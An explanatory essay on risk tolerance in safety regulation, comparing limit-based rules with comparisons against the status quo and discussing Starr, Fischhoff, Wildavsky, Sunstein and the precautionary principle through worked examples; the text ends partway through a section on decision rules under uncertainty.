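# Risk tolerance in safety decisions, and why the status quo is not zero risk

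## What risk tolerance and the status quo mean

Risk tolerance is the most risk that a person or institution will accept. Institutions usually state it as a limit, such as a number of deaths per million users. Regulators, engineers and companies use these limits to decide whether to allow a new drug, machine or technology. The status quo is the option of continuing as now, and it has risks of its own. A limit that applies only to the new option leaves those risks out of the decision.

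In a hypothetical example, a disease kills 30 of every 10,000 patients a year, and no treatment exists. A company develops a drug that would prevent 20 of those deaths but cause 5 others through side effects. The regulator's rule is to approve no drug that kills more than 1 patient in 10,000, so it follows the rule and rejects this one. As a result, 30 of every 10,000 patients still die each year. With the drug, 15 would have died, 10 from the disease and 5 from side effects.

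### The terms, applied to the drug

Risk means the combination of the probability and severity of harm. In *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list this as one of several ways to describe risk. Another is expected harm, such as the expected number of deaths in a year. They caution that no such measure is the risk itself, and that expected harm is informative for large populations and for individual risk but not otherwise. Expected harm works well in the drug example because the population is large and death is the only harm, so all the harms are equally severe and we can simply add and subtract deaths. Real cases are seldom this simple. If the drug prevented deaths but blinded some patients, someone would have to judge how many cases of blindness are as bad as one death.

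The regulator's risk tolerance is 1 death in 10,000. Professional glossaries define the term more loosely. Aven and colleagues define it as an attitude, and the *DHS Risk Lexicon* (US Department of Homeland Security [DHS], 2010) defines it as the degree to which an entity is willing to accept risk. A numerical limit turns that attitude into a standard that officials can check a drug against. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", so by that limit the regulator is right to call the drug unsafe, even though the patients who took it would be safer than the patients who did not.

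DHS has a separate entry for *acceptable risk*, which it defines as a risk for which no action is warranted at the time, given the costs and benefits of reducing it. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the available alternatives. The 30 deaths might have counted as acceptable while no drug existed, and might stop being acceptable once one appears, even though the disease has not changed. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) conclude that no all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society, because every acceptable-risk problem is a choice between alternatives (the next section sets out that comparison formally).

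The *status quo* in the example is the untreated disease, with its 30 deaths a year. A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which one measures an option's risk. People often take the status quo as their baseline, and DHS defines baseline risk as the current level of risk, with existing protective measures in place. Its lexicon adds that people often say "risk" when they mean this current level, and leave the reference point unstated. But the baseline need not be the status quo, and the choice matters a good deal for *marginal risk*, which is the difference between the risk with an option and the risk at the baseline:

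- Against the untreated disease, the drug's marginal risk is 15 minus 30, or 15 fewer deaths per 10,000.
- Suppose a rival treatment existed that left 12 deaths. Against that baseline the drug's marginal risk is 3 extra deaths.
- The regulator's own figure, 5 extra deaths, is the marginal risk for a healthy person who takes the drug, compared with a healthy person who does not. No patient is in that position.

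All of these figures are correct, so people who disagree about whether the drug "adds risk" may accept the same data but use different baselines.

The same care applies to criticism of safety measures. Some critics of rules on asbestos removal and toxic waste sites point to the injuries that cleanup workers suffer. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, replies that only the risk beyond what those workers would have faced in other jobs should be attributed to the cleanup.

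Wiener's article compares government regulation with medicine, where doctors were often hostile to the idea that treatment can cause injury and accepted it only gradually ("iatrogenic" means caused by care). He calls the risk that a measure is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and a risk that the measure itself creates or increases a *countervailing risk*. For someone taking aspirin, the headache is the target risk and a possible upset stomach is the countervailing risk. In the drug example, the target risk is death from the disease, which falls from 30 deaths to 10, and the countervailing risk is the 5 deaths from side effects. An *ancillary benefit* is a reduction in some risk the measure wasn't aimed at, as would happen if the drug also prevented a few strokes. *Net risk* is the total expected harm under an option, counting all of these effects. In the drug example, it is 15 deaths with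 the drug and 30 without it.

The labels "target risk" and "countervailing risk" depend on which act we call the safety measure. If the drug is the measure, the disease is the target risk. But the regulator presumably sees its rejection of the drug as the measure. The target risk is then the 5 deaths from side effects, and the countervailing risk is the 20 deaths the drug would have prevented. The totals are the same either way, which is a good reason to compare options by net risk.

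Net risk is not the only consideration. The 5 patients whom the drug kills may include some who would have survived the disease, and one can argue that a regulator should not trade their lives for the other 20. The example also assumes that everyone knows the numbers. A real regulator relies on trials that may have been too short to reveal the side effects or too small to establish the benefit, and a strict limit may be a sensible guard against a company's optimism. These are serious reasons for caution, but anyone who acts on them should have to state them, because they are reasons for choosing 30 deaths over an estimated 15. DHS defines risk acceptance as an "explicit or implicit decision not to take an action" that would affect a risk. By that definition, the regulator accepted the 30 deaths when it refused the drug, though it may have recorded only its refusal to accept 5.

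### Three claims that need different evidence

People who object to decisions like this one tend to make three claims in the same breath:

1. The status quo carries risk.
2. People treat the status quo as if it carried no risk.
3. Safety measures move risk and do not remove it.

The status quo carries risk in nearly every case, as death registers and accident statistics show. There are exceptions, such as a harmless food colouring that a new one would replace, but they are rare in disputes about safety. Because the claim is true so widely, it cannot by itself justify a particular change, though people sometimes want it to. If the drug in the example prevented only 4 deaths and still caused 5, the disease would still kill 30 in 10,000 untreated patients, and the status quo would be as risky as before. The regulator would be right to reject the drug, because 31 would die with it.

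The regulator's decision is poor evidence of whether people overlook that risk, because the officials may know about the 30 deaths. The law may let them consider only the harm that a drug does, or they may expect the public to blame them for 5 deaths from an approved drug but not for 20 deaths from a disease. Showing that people judge the status quo wrongly requires experiments in which they see the harm on both sides and still favour the current option, or inaction, more than the figures justify.

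The claim that safety measures only move risk is an empirical one, and it is true of some measures. Aven and colleagues define risk trade-offs as cases where an intervention against one risk *can* increase other risks or shift risk to other people. DHS gives the example of a guarded building, which may make an unguarded one more attractive to an attacker. The publisher's description of Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies, makes a stronger claim, that the American campaign to reduce health risks is "steadily creating new risks". Wiener is much more cautious in his article. He thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation helped more than they hurt overall, though he grants that this is hard to test, since nobody can observe the same decades without the regulation. He also expects that some of the trade-offs in his own list of examples will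 turn out to be exaggerated.

Airbags show why the claim that "safety measures move risk" has to be checked separately for each measure. Wiener cites figures that the US road safety agency published in 1997. Since the 1980s, driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 people, all of them children. Both kinds created a countervailing risk, but the driver's airbag saved about 79 lives for each death it caused, and the passenger's airbag about 5. The claim therefore describes the passenger's airbag fairly well and the driver's hardly at all, a difference that only a count of total harm could have shown.

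The three claims are also independent. A public that saw the dangers of the status quo clearly could still adopt measures that shifted harm onto someone else. And if a measure removes a great deal of harm from a status quo that people had wrongly thought safe, the claim about psychology holds but the claim about moving risk fails. Because evidence for one claim does not establish the others, the following sections are organized by type of evidence: formal argument and models, then experiments on judgement, then the record of real measures and of the limits that institutions set.

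### Two senses of "risk tolerance"

Decision analysts, who build mathematical models of choices under uncertainty, use "risk tolerance" to mean a number, R, that describes how averse a decision-maker is to gambles. Using its full name, the *risk-tolerance parameter*, distinguishes it from risk tolerance as a limit.

Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, gives the usual formula. The utility of an outcome worth x dollars, meaning how good that outcome is for the decision-maker, is

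u(x) = −exp(−x/R)

and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest average utility. When R is small the curve bends sharply, so a possible loss weighs much more than a gain of the same size. When R is very large the curve is almost straight, and the decision-maker goes by the average payoff alone.

You can roughly estimate R by finding the largest x at which you would still accept a coin toss that wins you x dollars or loses you half of x. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* credits this question to the decision analyst Bob Clemen. Solving the formula for these two outcomes gives x ≈ 0.96R, so x is a fair estimate of R.

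Analysts have used rules of thumb to set R for companies, and Bickel shows that these differ widely. One sets R at a sixth of the book value of a company's equity, another at a fifth of its market value, and a third, meant for the exploration units of oil and gas companies, at a quarter of the yearly exploration budget. For ExxonMobil in 2005, these rules give $18.5 billion, $70.4 billion and $0.241 billion. Under the book-value rule, the company should value a coin toss that wins $1 billion or loses $0.5 billion like a certain gain of about $235 million. Under the exploration-budget rule, it should value the same bet like a certain loss of about $333 million. R describes a preference between gambles, not a limit on what ExxonMobil may lose. A company with R at $18.5 billion could still accept a small chance of losing more than that if the likely gain were large enough.

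*Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* relates the risk-tolerance parameter R to the largest loss a decision-maker would accept at a given probability, however large the possible gain. With the formula above, doing nothing has a utility of −1. A gamble with probability p of losing L, and otherwise an unlimited gain, has a utility of −p·exp(L/R). The two are equal when L = R·ln(1/p). For a 1 in 20 chance of loss, ln(20) is about 3, so someone who would risk at most $3 million on those terms has an R of about $1 million.

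Even so, the two senses lead to different decisions in the drug example. Suppose a patient cares only about whether she survives the year. Her chance of dying is 30 in 10,000 without the drug and 15 in 10,000 with it. There are only two outcomes, and her risk-tolerance parameter, R, affects how much better survival is than death but not which is better. She should therefore take the drug whether she is very cautious or reckless. The regulator's limit would still keep it from her.

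## Why a risk can be judged only against its alternatives

The engineers who designed the first nuclear power stations needed to know how safe the stations had to be. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed an answer in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its established technologies. On that assumption, an analyst could infer the acceptable level of a new risk from the death statistics for old ones.

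Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving, flying and hunting with the money value of their benefits. He concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things they cannot avoid, such as electricity supply. For conventional electricity he counted about four deaths a year per million-kilowatt power station, and he used that figure as a criterion for nuclear power.

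If a nuclear station replaces a conventional one that causes four deaths a year, it is sensible to check that the nuclear station would cause no more than four, because those deaths would happen otherwise. But passing this test doesn't show that four deaths a year is acceptable, since the same test would have allowed forty if the conventional station caused forty.

### People choose options, and the risks come with them

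In a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a 1981 book, *Acceptable risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues answered Starr's question by arguing that people accept options, not risks. Fischhoff's 1994 article, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, illustrates the point with driving. A driver may overtake a slow car, despite the danger, to save time. The same driver may delay a trip home until well after the bars close, because waiting is only a small inconvenience and the roads will be safer. No fixed level of acceptable road risk explains both decisions. Fischhoff thinks people forget this so easily that they should perhaps drop the term "acceptable level of risk".

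The 1980 report sorts the methods for making such choices into professional judgement, bootstrapping and formal analysis.

Professional judgement means that technical experts devise the solution, as when an engineer sets the height of a flood bank using her training and her profession's codes. It is quick and draws on long experience. But her training does not cover how much farmland a town should give up to save a life. Experts can also be badly wrong about the facts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

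Bootstrapping means searching for historical precedents to guide new decisions, and Starr's method is an example. It makes the status quo the standard for what risks people should bear in the future. That would be reasonable if people had knowingly chosen today's risks, but Fischhoff points out that we can infer what people value from their behaviour only if we can identify the perceptions and constraints behind it. The perceptions are often wrong. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. On constraints, Fischhoff contrasts a middle-aged worker who lives beside a chemical plant for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened next door. The statistics don't distinguish between the two.

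The relationships that Starr found are also fragile. When Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined them, they reached different results.

Formal analysis models the problem and calculates the best decision. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst converts the consequences of each option into money. In decision analysis, the analyst uses the decision-maker's own utilities and probabilities. Both methods require the analyst to list the options, which makes the status quo harder to overlook, although analysts can still leave it out. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that the controlling factor in many of these decisions is how people define the problem, including which options and consequences they consider. For example, if an official counts only the deaths that a new product would cause, that choice does much to determine the decision before any calculation.

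Fischhoff and colleagues do not recommend formal analysis over the other approaches. They found that none of the approaches is always reliable, and they thought each one tends to favour particular interests and solutions, so choosing a method is a political decision. Bootstrapping, for instance, tends to suit established industries because the death tolls they already cause become the standard.

### The limit rule and the comparison rule

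Under the *limit rule*, a regulator accepts option a if

r(a) < T

where r(a) is the risk that a adds, meaning the expected harm that a would itself cause, and T is the limit. The regulator gives a no credit for any harm it would prevent.

Under the *comparison rule*, a regulator accepts a if

H(a) − B(a) < H(x) − B(x), for every alternative x

where H is an option's net risk and B is the value of its other benefits, such as convenience or money saved, in the same units as the harm. Continuing as now is always one of the alternatives.

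Suppose people in a town cross the river on an old ferry, and 8 of them die on it each year. A bridge would replace the ferry and cause 2 deaths a year in road accidents. A second boat would run alongside the ferry and add one death every two years. All the options cost the same and are equally useful. The town rejects anything new that would cause more than 1 death a year.

| Option | Deaths a year it would add | Total deaths a year | Limit rule | Comparison rule |
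|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ferry | none | 8 | no objection | reject |
| Replace the ferry with a bridge | 2 | 2 | reject | accept |
| Add a second boat | 0.5 | 8.5 | accept | reject |

Under the limit rule, the town rejects the option that would save 6 lives a year and allows one that causes a death every two years and brings no benefit.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Let q(a) be the existing harm that a would remove, and g(a) the further benefits it would bring compared with continuing as now. When the only alternative is to continue as now, the comparison rule reduces to

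r(a) < q(a) + g(a)

This looks like the limit rule, except that the limit is not fixed at T but rises with the good the option would do. The limit is 8 for the bridge and zero for the second boat.

The two rules agree, or nearly agree, when q(a) and g(a) are both close to zero, as with a new food colouring that replaces a harmless one. A regulator who follows the comparison rule then rejects anything that adds harm, and one who follows the limit rule rejects anything that adds harm of T or more, so the limit can wrongly let through only a little harm, less than T. This makes a strict limit a good rule for trivial products. The rules can disagree when an option does substantial good. If r(a) is above T but below q(a) + g(a), the limit keeps out an option that would leave people better off, and the loss can be far larger than T. The drug that would have halved the deaths from a disease was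 an example.

The result under the limit rule also depends on which option came first. A neighbouring town might already have the bridge when a company proposes to replace it with a ferry like the first town's. The ferry would add 8 deaths a year, so the town would reject it. With the same limit and the same estimates, one town would keep its ferry and the other its bridge, only because they started with different options. Under the comparison rule, both towns would choose the bridge.

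Decision theorists hold that outcomes your choice does not affect should not influence your decision, which Slovic and colleagues call the extended sure-thing principle. If 3 people a year drown while swimming in the river whatever the town does, the town can leave those deaths out of the comparison, because adding 3 to every total does not change the ranking. It has to count the deaths of the 8 ferry passengers, because the bridge would prevent them. A town that follows the limit rule leaves those deaths out too, as if its choice did not affect them.

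An option must beat the other alternatives as well as the status quo. Suppose the town could build the bridge with crash barriers for the same money, so that it caused only 1 death a year. The plain bridge would still be far safer than the ferry, but the comparison rule would no longer favour it. Fischhoff notes that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, calls a risk "tolerable" when people accept it only until a better trade-off appears. The alternatives also include other uses of the money and delay, which is worth something if the town expects to learn more or get a better design. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that American society spends heavily to reduce risk without looking closely at what it gets. They think it will keep paying too much for smaller health gains than it could achieve until it corrects imbalances in the cost-effectiveness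 of its policies.

The comparison rule requires more of the regulator than the limit rule does. To subtract B from H, someone has to decide how much convenience is worth a death, and Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that no value-free method exists for choosing between risky options. The regulator also needs probabilities for every alternative, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust fine distinctions between options, but a poor reason to leave out the status quo, which usually has the longest record. The town knows how many people the ferry kills but has to guess how many the bridge would kill.

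### Does caution favour the status quo?

Decision analysts use "risk aversion" to mean a dislike of gambles, and the status quo can be a gamble too. A regulator who defends the limit rule as ordinary caution because new things are risky may be overlooking the risk of keeping things as they are.

Suppose a household beside a river has a 50% chance of a flood that would cost it $100,000 if it does nothing. It can prevent the flood by building a wall for $60,000. Doing nothing costs $50,000 on average, which is less than the wall, so a household that cares only about average cost won't build it.

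Now suppose the household is cautious, with the exponential utility −exp(−x/R) and a risk-tolerance parameter R of 100. A loss of 100 means x = −100, so the flood has a utility of −exp(1), or about −2.718. Having no flood, at no cost, has a utility of −1. The average for doing nothing is

0.5 × (−2.718) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.859

The sure loss L that would be as bad as the risk satisfies exp(L/100) = 1.859, so L = 100 × ln(1.859), or about 62. The household would therefore pay up to that much to remove the risk. The wall costs 60, so the household builds it.

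More caution strengthens the case for the wall:

| Risk-tolerance parameter R | Sure loss as bad as doing nothing | Choice when the wall costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (no aversion to gambles) | 50 | do nothing |
| 200 | 56 | do nothing |
| 100 | 62 | build the wall |
| 50 | 72 | build the wall |

The switch comes at an R of about 122. Any household more cautious than that gives up the status quo because it is cautious. Insurance works on the same principle, since people pay more than their average loss to avoid a large one.

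Suppose instead that the household already pays 60 for a wall and is thinking of giving it up. The status quo is now the sure loss, and the change is the gamble. The figures are the same, so the household with an R of 100 keeps its wall, while the one that goes by averages stops paying. Risk aversion favours the wall whether or not the wall is the status quo.

This conclusion depends on expected utility being the right standard for choice. Slovic and colleagues defend that standard by arguing that it follows from principles any rational person would presumably accept. One is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, ending up with what they had at the start but 3 cents poorer. The principle gives no weight to the option that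 someone already has.

Caution can favour the status quo when the status quo is the more predictable option, and for a whole population it often is. The town can be fairly sure that the ferry will kill about 8 people next year. Suppose it thinks the bridge has a 95% chance of killing 2 people in that year and a 5% chance of a design flaw that would kill 60. The bridge's average is 4.9 deaths, well below the ferry's 8. Yet if the town applies exponential utility to deaths, with a risk-tolerance parameter of 20 deaths, the bridge is as bad as a certain loss of about 14, and the town keeps the ferry. This argument for the status quo is coherent, but the town would have to defend both its estimate of the design flaw and its particular aversion to large losses. The aversion is open to challenge because, over many such decisions, a town that reasons this way will let more people die than it needs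 to.

### The case for limits

Limits still have practical advantages. Fischhoff lists what people hope to gain from them. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators would settle the questions of value once, when they set the standard, and technical staff could then check compliance. The public could see how well the regulator was protecting it without understanding the technology. An agency that deals with thousands of products a year, most of them of little consequence, may do better with a crude limit than with a thorough comparison that it never has time to finish.

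A limit is also harder to manipulate. Under the comparison rule, a company that wants approval can exaggerate its product's benefits, make the status quo look worse than it is, or leave out a better alternative. The limit rule requires the regulator to check only one estimate, the harm that the product would cause. The company can still understate that harm, or split a large project into several small ones that each fall below T.

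The strongest moral argument concerns people who would be sacrificed to lower the total. Suppose one of the bridge's 2 yearly deaths is among the 200 residents of a village beside the approach road, who never took the ferry. The town's total drops from 8 deaths to 2, while each villager's risk rises from zero to 1 in 200 a year. Cost-benefit analysts often rely on the principle that a change is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Fischhoff objects that the principle does not require the winners to pay. He adds that people who doubt that society distributes its wealth fairly may reasonably expect to lose out repeatedly.

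Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, gives this concern a philosophical basis. He sets out the view that some goods are essential to a decent and independent life, and that a society owes them to its members ahead of its other aims. Physical safety, like health, is a strong candidate for such a good, because an accidental injury can impair a person's basic powers as much as an illness can. If safety is such a good, greater convenience for the rest of the town cannot justify the danger to the villagers.

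Fischhoff shares the concern for individuals but rejects limits that ignore benefits. He considers a rule that nobody who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. This protects individuals but ignores what they get in return, so the same limit applies to a worker who chose to live by the gate and a child who did not. He argues that no reasonable person would live by a rigid level of acceptable risk, and that a reasonable society should not want one level for all its technologies. He calls such a level logically indefensible unless someone has made a principled decision to ignore everything else.

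American law at the time gave agencies conflicting instructions on whether to weigh costs and benefits. Fischhoff read a 1987 court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, as barring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level of risk. On that reading, the agency had to ignore any benefit that cheaper operation might bring. A presidential order required agencies to analyse the total costs and benefits of significant regulations, but this analysis left out who bore the costs and who enjoyed the benefits. When the EPA surveyed the standards that governments and other institutions already used, it found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff saw this as an ominous sign for attempts to set such a level, but he would have considered it a serious indictment of the regulatory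 process if the agencies had made the same demands of very different technologies.

Fischhoff's own test is that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Benefits need not be money and can include a reduction in another risk. The bridge would fail this test unless the town gave the villagers something worth the danger. To stop anyone from using the test to extort payment, Fischhoff would judge the trade-off by what people with reasonable attitudes to risk would accept. He suggests that one sign of an unreasonable attitude is taking precautions that create more risk than they prevent, such as risking malnutrition to avoid minimal traces of pesticide. He would also have representative citizens settle the general trade-offs first, so that technical staff could apply them to each case. This would keep much of the convenience of a limit while taking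 benefits into account.

But Fischhoff's test doesn't determine whether the ferry or the bridge is better. Both might pass, if the passengers would rather risk the ferry than have no crossing and the town compensates the villagers. Or the bridge might fail the test only because the villagers would lose from it, and then 8 ferry passengers a year would go on dying. Giving a veto to everyone who stands to lose from a change favours the status quo, unless the people whom the status quo harms also have a veto.

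A town can give villagers and ferry passengers the same protection by applying its limit to each person's risk under every option. Suppose the ferry has 4,000 regular passengers, each with a risk of 1 in 500 a year, and the town decides that nobody should face more than 1 in 1,000. The bridge would exceed this limit for the villagers, but the ferry already exceeds it for the passengers, so the town can no longer reject the bridge and keep the ferry by default. A bypass around the village might bring everyone within the limit. If the town cannot afford one, every remaining option exceeds the limit for someone, and the town has to choose the least bad.

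## Whether avoiding a new risk makes people safer

The town could compare its ferry with a bridge because it had estimates for both. For a new technology, there may be no reliable estimate. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that leaving such a technology alone until someone proves it harmless is often the more dangerous course, though many people think it is the safe one.

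### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. Wildavsky had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted the article.

Wildavsky thought that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace learning by trial and error with a rule of "No trials without guarantees against error". Nobody can guarantee how a new thing will turn out, so the rule would block everything new, and he was sure it would have blocked the steam engine. It would also stop new things from becoming safer, because first models are rarely reliable and people have to build them to find and fix their faults.

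To people who would rather wait, he replied that "Inaction is also action". Waiting for all the facts before doing anything new is also an experiment, because people go on living with existing hazards. He therefore thought the useful question was who would bear what kind of risks. For nuclear power, that meant asking which other energy sources people could have within a decade at a price they would pay, and whether those were safer. He added that if the alternatives cost more, poor people would suffer in health as well as income.

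This shows that inaction needs a defence just as action does, but not that inaction is worse. Wildavsky claimed that experimenting is no riskier than waiting for all the facts before trying anything new. He gave no figures, and the claim is surely true of some technologies and false of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites asbestos, whose dangers regulators disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Trial and error works poorly when errors take decades to show. But asbestos doesn't support leaving things alone either, because once it was widely used it was part of the status quo, and caution would have meant changing that.

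Wildavsky also objected to people who make a risk assessment and then add "Let's be conservative". He argued that the assessment already weights each outcome by how awful it is, so the extra caution counts the same fear twice. This is double counting only if the assessment includes an aversion to gambles. An estimate of average deaths does not, so a town can apply its own aversion to such an estimate without counting it twice.

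In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that when some risk is inevitable, suppressing it in one place often just moves it elsewhere. They thought the move could be worse than the original risk. The people who now face the risk may be unused to it, and those who no longer face the old one may be more vulnerable if conditions change. But as the airbag figures showed, each measure needs its own count. (A later section sets out how analysts classify shifted risks.)

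Wildavsky proposed relying less on *anticipation*, predicting harm and preventing it, and more on *resilience*, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm would be, how probable it is and which remedy would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience, they add, needs much less prediction, but it requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organization that people can use on problems they did not foresee.

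They cite American death rates as evidence. Early in the twentieth century, typhoid killed about 27 of every 100,000 people a year, and by 1980 it killed almost nobody. Deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88% over the century. These figures show that a society can adopt many new technologies and become much safer, which weakens the case for a general fear of novelty. The figures are weaker evidence for favoring resilience over anticipation, because clean water and vaccines did much to reduce infectious disease, and both prevent harm in advance.

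The resilience strategy also harms people. In a passage quoted in AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), Wildavsky argues that a system becomes unable to adapt to new dangers if its parts never face risks. He denies that individuals must therefore give up life or limb for the whole. But the parts include the first patients to take a drug and the first families to live beside an industrial plant, and some of them will be injured so that others can learn.

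Wildavsky did not want to abandon anticipation. In the letter he favoured guarding against the most likely or most serious dangers and leaving the rest to resilience, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he still claimed only that resilience is usually better than anticipation.

### Does the precautionary principle forbid everything?

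The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for restricting activities that may cause serious harm, even before anyone has proved that they do. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner in the 1970s, and versions that differ a great deal have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter, stating that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

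The best-known objection to the strict versions comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment has a minimum of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

The strong principle forbids a regulator from approving the drug that would prevent 20 deaths and cause 5, because approval creates a risk of death from side effects. It also forbids refusing the drug, since that leaves a risk of death from the disease. Approving it for half the patients carries both risks, so that is forbidden too. Sunstein concludes that the strong principle is "literally paralyzing", because he thinks it leads to no decision at all rather than to bad decisions.

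People who use the principle seldom feel paralysed. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks, partly since losses loom larger to them than gains and partly since they think of nature as benign. (A later section covers experiments on these judgements.) As evidence, he notes that no country is cautious about everything. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. His account could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary self-interest. Sunstein himself mentions that European farmers appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors.

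Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its dangers were certain. He suggests that regulators match their response to the evidence of harm, with weak evidence leading to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. A weak version does not protect the status quo, because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for letting an existing activity continue to pollute.

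Critics sometimes attack a weak version of the precautionary principle as if it were a strong one. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an ordinance that San Francisco passed in 2003, and object that the principle excuses regulators from asking whether a rule's health gains exceed its health harms. But the quoted text only bars the city from treating a lack of full certainty as sufficient reason to postpone protective measures, so an official could obey it and still compare the harm a measure prevents with the harm it causes.

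The Wingspread Statement, the best-known strong version of the precautionary principle, is less one-sided than it looks in Sunstein's article. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote it at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. Sunstein quotes the sentences that call for precaution before proof and put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes more of the statement, which also requires an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". This requirement answers the charge that the statement's supporters ignored inaction, but it only partly solves the problem of paralysis, because it does not tell a regulator what to do when every alternative carries a risk.

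Strong versions of the precautionary principle favour the status quo most through the burden of proof. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions, and in the strictest, a regulator bans an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. The ferry would fail that test, and it keeps running only because nobody asks its owner for the proof. Sunstein credits Wiener with a practical argument for asking more of newcomers, which is that the company proposing an activity is best placed to produce information about it. That is a good reason to make the company pay for studies, but it doesn't justify treating the existing hazard as zero when the results come in.

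### Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a stronger principle by limiting it to certain cases. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and the probabilities are unknown. Under maximin you choose B, which seems right.

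Maximin is a bad rule in general. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two situations holds. Maximin selects the first option and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would select the same option even if the good situation were 99% likely. Gardiner therefore adapted conditions from John Rawls, a political philosopher who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and applied the rule only when all of these hold:

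1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner gives insurance as an everyday case and thinks the conditions may fit climate change. The conditions do not favour the status quo as such. The second and third together imply that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, and the status quo often does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. A patient with a fatal disease who refuses an experimental drug has no guarantee of an acceptable outcome. If her disease is certain to kill her and the drug can do nothing worse, maximin gives her no reason to refuse.

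Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that maximin is sensible under Rawls's conditions but thinks it causes serious problems outside them. Removing the worst case may impose high costs, give up very large benefits, or create new risks that are just as uncertain. People deciding about a medicine or a source of energy usually care about the gains. Regulators can often decide without probabilities or maximin. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it whatever the probabilities are.

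Other rules that need no probabilities can contradict maximin about whether to act. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. People can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to the animals that drink the water, or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks the treatment would save the lake, another that the lake will recover either way, and a third that it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. An option's "regret" in each case is how much worse it turns out than the other option would have.

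| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

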